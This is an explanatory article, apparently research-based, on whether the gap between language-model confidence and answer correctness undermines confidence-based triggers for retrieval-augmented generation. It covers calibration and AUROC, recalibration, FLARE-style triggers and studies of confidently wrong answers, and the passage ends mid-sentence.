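# Whether a mismatch between model confidence and answer correctness undermines confidence-based triggers for retrieval

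## Confidence-based retrieval triggers and the case against them

A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. In the process, the parameters come to store many facts, so the model can answer a question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" from its parameters alone. This stored knowledge has gaps, especially for rare facts, specialist facts and events after training. Retrieval fills some of them by fetching documents from outside the model and adding them to its input before it answers. This combination is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

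A system that can answer from memory or retrieve information first needs a rule for choosing between them. One common rule, the confidence-based trigger, uses the model's own confidence. The system scores how certain the model is of its answer from memory. If the score reaches a threshold, the system returns that answer; if not, it retrieves information and the model answers again. But language models are sometimes confident when wrong and unsure when right, so the rule can skip necessary lookups and make unnecessary ones. Researchers who have tested such triggers disagree about how much damage this does.

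### Why a system might not retrieve every time

Retrieval costs money and takes time. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches by its Claude models, according to its documentation page *Web search tool*. The customer also pays for the search results as input tokens, in the current turn and in later ones, and the model's output pauses while a search runs. Retrieving documents from a local collection also adds tokens. In *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) found that three commercial models used an average of 529 tokens per question when they answered from memory, and about 1,200 when they first read up to five passages.

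Retrieval can also make answers worse. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, tested Qwen3-32B on trivia questions. The model got 68.2% right from memory but only 61.6% after reading five passages from a Wikipedia index of 3.5 million, because the passages often displaced an answer it already had. Wang, Wei and Ling (2025), in *Retrieval as a Decision*, found a larger drop with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 80.8% to 67.6%, and attributed it to distracting passages among the top search results.

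Whether retrieval helps overall depends heavily on what there is to find and how well the search finds it. When Dong and colleagues gave each question its own small pool of candidate passages, which usually contained the answer, retrieving five passages raised the smaller Qwen3-8B's score from 54.1% to 84.1%. With the Wikipedia index, the same model reached only 55.5%.

A system that could tell which questions need a lookup would save money and, when search is imperfect, give better answers. Model confidence is only one possible way to identify those questions. *Gemini API and Google AI Studio now offer Grounding with Google Search* (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2024) described a Google feature that scored each prompt from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to benefit from a search, and searched when the score was above a default threshold of 0.3. Anthropic says Claude searches when a request depends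 on recent or changing information, and answers directly on settled matters such as mathematics or coding concepts. Neither company describes the decision as a threshold on the model's confidence in its answer.

### What counts as confidence

A confidence signal is any score that a system uses to estimate the model's certainty in an answer. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025), a comparison of 35 methods, divides these signals into white-box signals, which require access to the model's internal values, and black-box signals, which require only its output text.

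The white-box signals that need the least compute come directly from the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia and gives Canberra 0.55, Sydney 0.40 and Melbourne 0.05. The maximum probability is 0.55, and the margin between the top two options is 0.15. The entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how widely the probability spreads over all the options. It is 0.85 here (with natural logarithms) and would be 0 if the model put all the probability on one city. These scores can conflict for the same answer. If Canberra stays at 0.55 but nine other cities get 0.05 each, the margin rises to 0.50, which suggests more certainty, while the entropy rises to 1.68, which suggests less.

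Most answers are several tokens long, so a system has to combine the tokens' probabilities. Dong and colleagues average the logarithms of the probabilities over the length of the answer, and *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) uses the negative of the same kind of average to measure uncertainty. If an answer's four tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, their joint probability is about 0.22, but averaging the logarithms and converting back to a probability gives about 0.68. Wang and colleagues score only the first 20 tokens of a draft, which saves the time of generating the rest.

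Agreement among repeated samples can be measured from the model's text output alone. The system asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the answers match. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses five samples and defines confidence as the share that match the model's default answer, so three matches give a confidence of 0.6. A plain count of matches understates agreement when the model phrases one answer in several ways. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping the samples by meaning and computing the entropy over the groups. For example, "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" belong to one group, and ten samples that split eight to two between Canberra and Sydney have a semantic entropy of 0.50. *To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?* (Dhole, 2025) tests several related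 measures as triggers, including the number of groups. All of these methods require several answers for every question, which reduces any savings from skipping retrieval.

A system can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. If the model replies "Canberra, 90%", its stated confidence is 0.9. Sah and colleagues used this method because none of the three commercial services they tested exposed usable token probabilities. It adds little overhead, but the percentage is generated text like any other, and the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that models tend to give high, round figures. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a variant that trains a model to emit an uncertainty marker partway through its reasoning, which triggers the search.

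Other methods read the model's internal states, which are the lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes text. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on the internal states behind right and wrong answers, then use it to estimate the chance that a new answer is right. *SeaKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) instead samples 20 continuations, records the internal state at the end of each, and measures how much the 20 states differ using the determinant of their Gram matrix (a table of the similarity between every pair). Nearly identical states give a small determinant and so a low uncertainty. Developers who can only send text to a commercial model and get text back cannot use these signals.

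### FLARE, an early confidence trigger

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built an early trigger of this kind and named it FLARE, for forward-looking active retrieval. They had long answers in mind. A summary of Joe Biden's life may need one document for his education and another for the date on which he announced his presidential campaign, and a single search on his name can miss both. FLARE therefore makes a new retrieval decision at every sentence:

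1. The model drafts the next sentence from the user's request and the text so far, without retrieved documents.
2. The system compares the probability of every token in the draft with a threshold θ between 0 and 1.
3. If every token reaches θ, the draft stands and the model goes on to the following sentence.
4. If even one token falls below θ, the system makes a search query out of the draft, fetches documents, puts them in front of the user's request, and has the model write the sentence again.

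At θ = 0 FLARE never retrieves, and at θ = 1 it retrieves for every sentence. Since one weak token is enough, the rule is stricter than an average. The four-token answer with a per-token average of 0.68 would trigger a search at θ = 0.5, because of its single token at 0.3. Long sentences trigger more easily than short ones for the same reason: if each token had an independent 5% chance of dipping below θ, a sentence of 20 tokens would set off a search 64% of the time. (Real tokens are not independent, so the figure only illustrates the direction.)

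In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware. Searching with that sentence could return pages about the wrong university, so FLARE either removes the low-probability tokens from the query or has a second model turn them into a question, "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" This works only if the model gave the wrong university a low probability. If every token had a high probability, the false sentence would pass FLARE's confidence check and stay in the answer.

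To justify their design, Jiang and colleagues cite earlier studies and write that large models tend to be well calibrated, which means roughly that their probabilities match how often they are right, and that "low probability/confidence often indicates a lack of knowledge". The word "often" is a fair hedge, but the trigger also depends on two assumptions that the quoted claim doesn't cover. High probability must indicate that the model has the knowledge, since that is what justifies skipping the search, and the search must find what the model lacks.

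Later variants mostly change how the confidence score is calculated. *DRAGIN* (Su, Tang and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each token's entropy by the attention weight it receives from later tokens, and excludes words such as "the", so that uncertainty over a filler word does not trigger a search. SeaKR instead retrieves when the differences among its 20 internal states exceed a threshold.

Many newer tests use a simpler design with one retrieval decision per question. The model gives a provisional answer with confidence c, and the system returns that answer if c is at least some threshold τ. Otherwise, the system fetches documents and the model answers again. She et al. and Sah et al. both test this design, with up to five passages per retrieval. Wang et al. describe two ways to choose τ using a sample of development questions. One sets τ so that a chosen share of the questions, say 20%, triggers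 retrieval. The other picks the τ that gives the most right answers.

### The argument against the trigger

The case against these triggers has four steps.

1. A trigger is good only so far as low confidence picks out the questions where retrieval helps.
2. Confidence does not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.
3. Even perfect separation of right from wrong would not pick out the questions where retrieval helps.
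4. So the mismatch between confidence and correctness undermines the trigger.

The opening premise is nearly a truism, and people who build triggers accept it. The retrieval benefit of a question, Δ, is the quality of the answer with retrieval minus its quality without retrieval. If the provisional answer is the one the model would have given anyway, total quality under a trigger equals total quality from memory plus the sum of Δ over the questions the trigger sends to retrieval. The confidence score affects this total only by determining which questions are sent.

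Wang and colleagues turn this into an explicit assumption, which they call usefulness calibration. It holds if there is a threshold where Δ averages zero or more for questions on the uncertain side and zero or less for questions on the certain side. A trigger set near that threshold then roughly matches or beats the better of always retrieving and never retrieving. They note that no such threshold may exist if retrieval mostly helps on questions where the model looks certain and mostly hurts where it looks unsure. Sah and colleagues add a penalty for each lookup, so retrieval is worthwhile only when the expected Δ exceeds that penalty. She and colleagues agree that adaptive retrieval relies on this premise, but call it largely untested on questions of a different kind or difficulty, which in their field means the specialist questions that doctors face.

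The claim that confidence does not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones is empirical, and it covers two errors with different consequences. A confidently wrong answer does not trigger the lookup that might have corrected it. A correct answer with low confidence triggers an unnecessary lookup, which wastes money and, as the Wikipedia results of Dong and colleagues show, can replace the right answer with a wrong one. The claim also depends on what "reliably" means, because a score can rank right answers above wrong ones most of the time and still let many errors through. A score can also be poorly calibrated, with values far from the actual rate of correct answers, and still discriminate well between right and wrong answers (usually measured by AUROC).

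Even a confidence score that flagged every wrong answer and no right one would flag some questions that a lookup wouldn't help, because the collection lacks the fact, the search misses it, or the model misreads the passage. Lin and colleagues make the same point about AI systems that act over many steps. Two situations can be equally likely to go wrong but differ greatly in how much an intervention would help.

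The two claims also call for different remedies. A better confidence estimate should fix the problem if it is one of telling right answers from wrong ones, but even a perfect estimate would not solve it if the problem is that retrieval can't correct every wrong answer.

### Three meanings of "undermines"

The conclusion that the mismatch undermines the trigger is too vague to test. It might mean that the trigger does worse than a perfect one, no better than retrieving at random, or worse than always retrieving. These meanings can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows.

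In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, a model answers 60 correctly from memory. Retrieval would correct 16 of the 40 wrong answers and spoil 6 of the 60 right ones. A confidence trigger retrieves for 40 of the 100 questions, including 10 of the 16 that retrieval would correct and 3 of the 6 that it would spoil.

| Policy | Lookups | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0 | 60 |
| Retrieve for 40 questions at random | 40 | 64 (on average) |
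| Confidence trigger | 40 | 67 |
| Always retrieve | 100 | 70 |
| Perfect trigger | 16 | 76 |

The trigger gets nine fewer answers right than a perfect trigger would. Every real rule falls short of the perfect one, including rules that ignore confidence, so the shortfall is hardly an objection to this trigger. A perfect trigger would require knowing in advance how every lookup will turn out. Sah and colleagues can construct one only after the fact, by answering each question with and without retrieval and keeping the better answer, and they describe it as impossible to deploy.

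The perfect trigger still helps show what is lost by detecting wrong answers rather than fixable ones. A score that separated right from wrong answers without error would send all 40 wrong answers to retrieval. It would end up with 76 right answers, as the perfect trigger does, but would use 40 lookups instead of 16. If answers are simply right or wrong and lookups are unlimited, the extra lookups are therefore the only loss. If only 16 lookups were available, the perfect trigger would fix 16 answers, but the score would fix six or seven on average because it can't tell which errors are fixable.

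Matched random retrieval is a much more serious test. It retrieves for as many questions as the trigger does but picks them at random, and in the example it gets four more answers right than memory alone. In a comparison with never retrieving, those four answers would be wrongly attributed to the confidence score. Sah and colleagues build the control by putting the questions in a fixed arbitrary order and retrieving for as many as the trigger did, separately for each model and each set of questions. Dong and colleagues set a harder standard, the best policy that ignores the individual question and stays under the same cap on passages, whether that is one passage for every question or five for a random fifth of them. They also count the time the trigger takes to produce the provisional answer, which in their measurements is nearly as long as answering with one passage. If a trigger cannot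 beat such a control, its confidence score adds nothing to the decision. The trigger in the example beats the simple random control, with 67 correct answers to 64.

The trigger gets 67 answers right, while always retrieving gets 70 but needs 60 more lookups. At $10 per 1,000 searches, those lookups cost 60 cents, or 20 cents per extra right answer, not counting tokens and waiting time. A hospital would readily pay that, but a free trivia app might not. She and her colleagues argue that in medicine, a missed piece of evidence can do far more harm than a delay. The comparison also depends on search quality, even if the confidence scores stay the same. If retrieval spoiled 20 right answers instead of 6, and the trigger still prevented half of those losses, always retrieving would get 56 answers right and the trigger would get 60, no better than never retrieving.

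## Two ways confidence can fail to match correctness

A model's confidence can fail to match its correctness in two ways. The confidence values may be inaccurate, as when a model reports 95% for answers that are right only 70% of the time. The ranking may also be uninformative, because wrong answers get as much confidence as right ones. A retrieval trigger can usually still work with inaccurate values, since whoever sets the threshold can allow for them, but no threshold can make up for an uninformative ranking.

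### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration requires that P(right | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

Nobody can check every value of p with a finite number of answers, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence. In each bin b they compare the share of right answers, acc(b), with the average confidence, conf(b). The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

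ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and the best possible ECE is 0. Suppose one bin holds 60% of a model's answers, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 70%, and a second bin holds the other 40%, with an average confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 50%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.19.

The result depends on the bins. Guo and colleagues make them equally wide, while Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, uses 15 bins with equal numbers of answers. Lin and colleagues warn that such choices can change which method scores best. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that binning can also hide errors. For example, a bin might hold 65 right answers, all with confidence 0.61, and 35 wrong ones, all with confidence 0.69. The share of right answers is 0.65 and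 the average confidence is 0.64, so the bin looks nearly perfect, even though every wrong answer has higher confidence than every right one.

### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of right answers that score at or above a threshold against the share of wrong answers that do, for every possible threshold.

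The area under the curve has a simpler meaning, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet. Someone draws one right answer and one wrong answer at random and bets that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets they would win, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ × P(c_right = c_wrong)

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank wrong answers higher. At 1, every right answer outranks every wrong one. A threshold can separate the two groups completely only in that case, leaving no confidently wrong answers and no correct answers with low confidence.

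AUROC can also mislead, because it averages over all thresholds while a trigger uses only one. Two scores with the same AUROC can perform differently at that threshold. Lin and colleagues add that answer length can inflate AUROC. If long answers are wrong more often, a score that mostly tracks length will seem to detect errors.

### Neither one guarantees the other

A model that is right on 60% of questions and reports 60% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5. A trigger that retrieves when confidence is below a threshold would retrieve for every question if the threshold were above 0.6, and for none otherwise. To retrieve for only some of the questions, the system would have to break the ties at random, which is matched random retrieval.

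Another model with the same accuracy could report 99% confidence whenever it is right and 95% whenever it is wrong. With a separate bin for each value, its ECE is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.95, or about 0.39, which is very poor. But its AUROC is 1, and a trigger with a threshold of 0.97 would send every wrong answer to retrieval and no right ones.

Real models are less extreme, but they can still have one property without the other. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) reports an average correlation of only −0.147 between ECE and AUROC across models. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on a hard multiple-choice benchmark and likewise found that good calibration did not ensure good ranking of errors.

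ECE can improve while AUROC worsens. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On grade-school math problems, the model's ECE improved from 0.069 to 0.047, while its AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. When an overconfident model gets more answers right, its accuracy moves closer to its confidence, even if its confidence has become a worse guide to which answers are wrong.

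### An example with 1,000 questions

Most confidence scores fall between these extremes. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions from memory and its score has only two levels, confident and unconfident.

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 500 | 150 | 650 | 77% |
| Unconfident | 100 | 250 | 350 | 29% |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 60% |

If the threshold lies between the two levels, the 150 are wrong answers with high confidence and the 100 are correct answers with low confidence. Confidence is informative here, since a confident answer is right 77% of the time and an unconfident one only 29%.

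To get the AUROC, pair each of the 600 right answers with each of the 400 wrong ones, which makes 240,000 pairs.

- The right answer has the higher score in 500 × 250 = 125,000 pairs.
- The two answers tie in 500 × 150 + 100 × 250 = 100,000 pairs.
- The wrong answer has the higher score in 100 × 150 = 15,000 pairs.

With ties counted as half, the AUROC is (125,000 + 50,000) / 240,000, or about 0.73.

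The trigger retrieves for the 350 unconfident answers, and 250 of those are wrong. A random choice of 350 questions would include only 140 wrong answers on average. So a score with an AUROC of 0.73, which misses more than a third of the errors, still finds them far better than chance. (How many of the 250 a lookup would correct depends on the fix rate, the share of wrong answers that retrieval makes right.)

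None of these figures depends on the confidence values assigned to the two levels. If the model reports 0.95 when it is confident and 0.60 when it is not, its ECE is 0.65 × (0.95 − 0.77) + 0.35 × (0.60 − 0.29), or about 0.23. If a developer relabels the two levels 0.77 and 0.29, the ECE drops to nearly zero, but the AUROC is still 0.73 and the same 150 wrong answers are still at the higher confidence level.

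### Why rescaling leaves the ranking alone

This kind of relabeling is called recalibration. A developer takes a sample of questions with known answers, compares the model's confidence with its accuracy, and fits a function f that turns the old scores into more accurate ones. Many such functions preserve order, meaning that higher scores stay higher and equal scores stay equal, so they cannot change AUROC. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, normally works this way.

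1. Take any right answer, with score a, and any wrong answer, with score b. The pair adds 1 to the AUROC count if a > b, ½ if a = b, and 0 if a < b.
2. After rescaling, the scores are f(a) and f(b). Because f preserves order, f(a) > f(b) exactly when a > b, and f(a) = f(b) exactly when a = b.
3. Every pair therefore adds the same amount as before. AUROC is the average over all pairs, so it stays the same.

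For the same reason, recalibration doesn't change a trigger's decisions if the threshold moves from τ to f(τ). The old rule answers from memory when c ≥ τ, and the new rule does so when f(c) ≥ f(τ). These conditions hold for exactly the same questions, so the trigger keeps its bad decisions as well as its good ones.

Some functions, such as the rising step function fitted by isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, never reverse the order of two scores but do merge neighboring ones into ties. The ties can shift AUROC a little, but they don't let a trigger make any decisions it couldn't make with the original scores. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove that for any threshold on the recalibrated score, some threshold on the original score makes the same decisions.

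### What miscalibration does to a trigger

Miscalibration that leaves the order intact can therefore harm a trigger only through a badly placed threshold, though the harm can be severe. Suppose the developer of the 1,000-question system wants to retrieve whenever an answer is more likely wrong than right, and so sets τ at 0.5. With the original scores of 0.95 and 0.60, the system never retrieves, and it returns all 400 wrong answers unchecked. With the recalibrated scores of 0.77 and 0.29, it retrieves for the 350 unconfident answers. Moving τ to 0.7 on the original scores would have had the same effect. A developer can just as easily cause too much retrieval by recalibrating without changing the threshold. A τ of 0.8 works well on the original scores, but both recalibrated scores fall below it, so the system would retrieve for every question.

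Developers who choose τ from a sample of questions avoid the problem without recalibration. Both methods Wang and colleagues describe for choosing τ this way depend only on the order of the scores. Calibration matters more when developers have no sample, or when they want to read the threshold as a probability and weigh it against the resources a search uses.

A sample is useful for recalibration only if later questions resemble it. Suppose the same model gets only 300 of 1,000 questions right on a harder set, but five in six of its right answers and three in eight of its wrong ones are still confident, as before. The AUROC is still 0.73, but there are now 250 confident right answers and about 263 confident wrong ones, so a confident answer is right only 49% of the time. The recalibrated score of 0.77 is now far too high. A system that uses it to decide when to answer from memory will overestimate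 how often those answers are right, even though the ranking is unchanged.

Scores can also bunch up so much that the threshold becomes hard to use. Xie and colleagues had Qwen3-4B judge whether its own answers to trivia questions were correct and used the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. Most of the scores were near 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.90 increased the share of questions that triggered retrieval only from 21.5% to 30.6%. A developer who wanted to retrieve for half the questions would need a threshold above 0.90. That works as long as rounding hasn't made the scores in that range equal, which would erase part of their ranking.

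### Why a threshold cannot repair discrimination

Raising the threshold τ triggers retrieval for more of the confidently wrong answers but also for more right answers, and lowering it has the opposite effect. In the 1,000-question example, a threshold can trigger retrieval for no questions, for the 350 unconfident ones, or for all of them, and none of these options reduces both error counts (150 and 100).

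Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example of the loss. Half of the cases have a 90% chance of being positive and the other half have a 10% chance, but all of them get a score of 0.5. The score is perfectly calibrated, since half of all cases are positive, but it doesn't distinguish the two groups, and no function of the score can recover the difference. *proxymate* (2026), a work on the statistics of substitute measurements, concludes that a score with poor discrimination needs to be replaced rather than adjusted.

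Grimbly measured how this affects systems that pass uncertain questions to a human. Across seven models and 16 African languages, a model could on average answer only 7.6% of multiple-choice questions itself without exceeding its error rate in English. Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share stayed at about 7.5%. A perfect confidence ranking of the same answers would have raised the share to 51%.

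### Recalibration that does change the order

The proof covers a single order-preserving function applied to the final score. Other methods called recalibration can improve or damage discrimination.

Temperature scaling is the main example. It divides the model's raw token scores by a constant, the temperature, before they become probabilities, so a temperature below 1 exaggerates the differences between options. The options within a question keep their order, but the order of different questions by top probability can change. Suppose the two sets of probabilities in the Canberra example belong to two different questions. Both have a top probability of 0.55, but one has Sydney at 0.40 and the other has nine cities at 0.05 each. At a temperature of 0.5, the top probabilities become 0.65 and 0.93 respectively.

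Temperature also affects which answers a model samples, and so how often the samples agree. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) fitted one temperature for each model and dataset, then computed semantic entropy from ten samples per question. For a Qwen model on trivia questions, the AUROC rose from 0.76 at the default temperature to 0.85 at the fitted one. This doesn't contradict the proof, because changing the temperature changed the samples.

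Rescaling each topic separately is another exception. Suppose a model reports 70% confidence on its right trivia answers and 60% on its wrong ones, but 95% and 90% on medical questions. The ranking is perfect within each topic, but if the four groups are equally large, the AUROC over all the questions is only 0.75, because wrong medical answers rank above right trivia answers. Subtracting 30 points from the medical scores raises it to 1. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) found a similar effect in real scores. In 66 comparisons, the score with the higher AUROC on every individual task had the lower AUROC on some mixture of the tasks. Rescaling each task separately removed all 66 reversals without changing any AUROC within a task. A trigger could get the same benefit from a separate threshold for each topic, if the system can tell which topic a question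 belongs to.

### Why a calibrated model is still confidently wrong

A confidently wrong answer does not prove that a model is badly calibrated. A well-calibrated model gets one in ten of its 90%-confidence answers wrong. A model that got all of them right would be miscalibrated, because its confidence would be too low.

With a calibrated score, the expected error rate among answers that skip retrieval is 1 minus their average confidence. If 650 answers clear a threshold of 0.9 and their average confidence is 0.95, about 33 of them will be wrong. This estimate helps the developer choose a threshold, but it doesn't identify which answers are wrong. The recalibrated model in the 1,000-question example is calibrated at both of its confidence levels and still gives 150 confidently wrong answers.

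Lin and colleagues cite a related theoretical result by Kalai and Vempala, which shows that a language model calibrated on its training text must sometimes fabricate, so better calibration alone cannot remove these errors. The rate of fabrication depends on how common facts that appear only once are in that text.

### A warning about the word "calibration"

Many authors use "calibration" for both properties. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) calls ECE and a ranking measure "two complementary calibration metrics". *CALIBER* (2026) explains the difference between the properties but lists AUROC under the heading "Calibration Metrics". *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), an early comparison of ways to elicit confidence from language models, however, separated the two, using ECE for calibration and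 AUROC for what it called failure prediction.

The loose usage matters when someone credits better calibration for a better trigger. Xie and colleagues gave it the credit when further training made Qwen3-4B's retrieval decisions more efficient on trivia questions. The training cut the ECE on those questions from 0.255 to 0.050, but it also raised the AUROC from 0.829 to 0.908. Only a change in ranking, which AUROC measures, can help a trigger choose better questions for the same number of lookups.

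## Confidently wrong answers

Skipping retrieval for a confidently wrong answer does harm only if retrieval would have corrected the answer, which depends a good deal on how the error arose.

### Where the errors come from

Models learn some falsehoods from their training text. Plenty of web pages claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and a model trained on them may repeat the claim with high probability. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that models reproduce errors in their data, though post-training (the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) removes some popular misconceptions. An encyclopedia article would usually correct the claim about the wall, but a search of the open web might return the kind of page the model learned it from.

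Other answers are wrong because they have gone out of date. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) lists outdated training data among the usual explanations for false output. A model whose training text ends in early 2022 will name Elizabeth II as the British monarch with high confidence, because she appears as monarch throughout that text. Retrieval is most useful for errors like this, as long as the documents are newer than the change. A stored copy of Wikipedia from 2021 would only confirm the old answer. A better confidence estimate probably wouldn't help, because the model's parameters contain no information about the change.

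A model can also guess a familiar name that fits the question. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model had to identify a film's director and wrote "Mario Camerini", a real Italian director but the wrong one. DRAGIN, the trigger that weights each token's entropy by attention, gave that name a low uncertainty score but gave a high score to "II", a token the model had copied from the question.

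Even when retrieval happens, it does not always fix this kind of error. In a second example from Min and colleagues, the model had to name the mother of the director of *Polish-Russian War*. It wrote that Igor Maslennikov directed the film, but the director was Xawery Żuławski. DRAGIN's uncertainty score stayed low on Maslennikov and rose only at "Natalia", the first name that the model gave his mother, so the system searched for "Igor Maslennikov mother". FLARE also searched with the wrong director in its query, and neither system recovered from the error. A single search with the original question did lead the model to Żuławski, though not to his mother. So a confident error early in an answer can prevent a search at that point and also put wrong information into a later query.

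Min and colleagues, who propose a rival trigger that doesn't use confidence, hand-picked these two cases, and their broader evidence is more mixed. They grouped questions by how often the names in them occur in the training text of the model OLMo-2-7B. Confidence triggers were competitive for names that occur 11 to 1,000 times and did worse on more frequent names. Min and colleagues suspect that the model is overconfident about familiar names, which fits the film examples, but the final score could have fallen for other reasons. For names that occur ten times or fewer, FLARE and DRAGIN retrieved documents but scored almost the same as the model without retrieval.

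Finally, the wording of a prompt can make a model give a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly named hydrogen chloride as the gas that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off. When the same question followed a few chatty sentences about a school project, the model answered "hydrogen gas" with a probability of 0.98. Retrieving a passage about the acid would probably correct the error, but asking the question again without the chatty sentences might also work and would take fewer resources than a search.

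### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Simhi and colleagues wanted to show that a model can be certain and wrong even when it isn't ignorant. They used two collections of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Their main models were Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version (one with further training to follow requests). The procedure had four steps:

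1. The model answers each question six times after seeing three worked examples. One answer takes the most probable token at every step, and five involve some randomness. The model counts as knowing the answer only if it is consistently right, by exact match with the reference answer.
2. The model gets the same question after a new introduction. In the "child" prompt, someone with a big school project asks for help with the tricky parts. In the "Alice and Bob" prompt, two students face a hard test that they only need to pass. Alice, "the smarter of the two", asks the questions and Bob does his best to answer. The prompt adds that a guess is better than no answer, and it contains deliberate spelling mistakes.
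3. The researchers collect the answers that are now wrong. They discard synonyms, near matches and other doubtful cases, which removes between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors.
4. They measure certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token of the answer, the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, and semantic entropy over repeated samples.

An answer counted as certain if it scored above a threshold, which was chosen to minimize the combined number of wrong answers above it and right answers below it. The sample used to choose it had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. With the natural mix, in which errors are rare, the threshold would have been lower and more errors would have scored above it.

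Between 10% and 40% of the errors had confidence above the best threshold, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. With the child prompt, for example, the base Mistral model gave 691 wrong answers and 18,916 right ones to trivia questions that it had passed in the first step. About 20% of those errors were above the threshold on token probability, or roughly 0.7% of those questions. Simhi and colleagues chose the prompts to elicit errors, so these percentages do not estimate how often confident errors occur in everyday use.

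Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct. Simhi and colleagues print six examples, one for each model. In one, the model answers "species richness" when asked for the measure of how many different species live in an area. The reference answer is "biodiversity", but "species richness" is the more exact term. In another, the model says that Molly Parker played the mother in *Lost in Space*, which is true of the 2018 remake, while the reference answer is June Lockhart, from the original series. Answers can also be labelled "certain" when their probability is fairly low, as with "species richness", which had a probability of only 0.31.

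Simhi and colleagues tested whether the confident errors were mere noise by checking whether the two prompts produced the same ones. They measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For comparison, they drew 10,000 random subsets of the same size from all the errors. For the base Llama model on trivia questions, with confidence measured by token probability, the confident errors overlapped by 27%, against about 4% for random subsets. All the other comparisons also exceeded chance, though some by much less.

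The 27% overlap shows that many confident errors recur, but most of those that occurred under either prompt did not occur under both. The overlap is also weaker evidence about confidence than it seems, because the same Llama model's *least* certain errors overlapped by 18%. Some of the consistency therefore comes from questions keeping similar certainty scores under both prompts, whether those scores are high or low.

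### Ordinary prompts and instruction tuning

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, October 2025), a follow-up, partly addresses the worry about contrived prompts. It sorts errors by whether the model's parameters contain the correct answer and whether the model gives the wrong one with high certainty. It uses the same knowledge test but adds prompts that ask for truthful answers, prompts written in the voice of a particular kind of person, and 56 "realistic" prompts that human annotators rated as neutral.

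The neutral wording helped only a little. With realistic prompts, the three base models failed on 4% to 5% of the trivia questions they knew and 7% to 11% of the Natural Questions. The Alice and Bob prompt raised those ranges to 4% to 6% and 9% to 14%. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, correctly gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

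Across models and measures, an average of 9% to 43% of errors under realistic prompts had certainty above the best threshold. Combining the two rates suggests that the base Mistral model gives confident wrong answers to about 1% of the known trivia questions and nearly 4% of the known questions from Natural Questions. These figures come from small models tested on benchmark questions, so they are not estimates for current commercial systems.

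Both papers conclude that instruction-tuned models are less well calibrated. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. But a shift in the values need not hurt a trigger, since a developer can raise the threshold. A fairer comparison is the share of errors above each version's own best threshold, and there the results of Simhi and colleagues in *HACK* point both ways:

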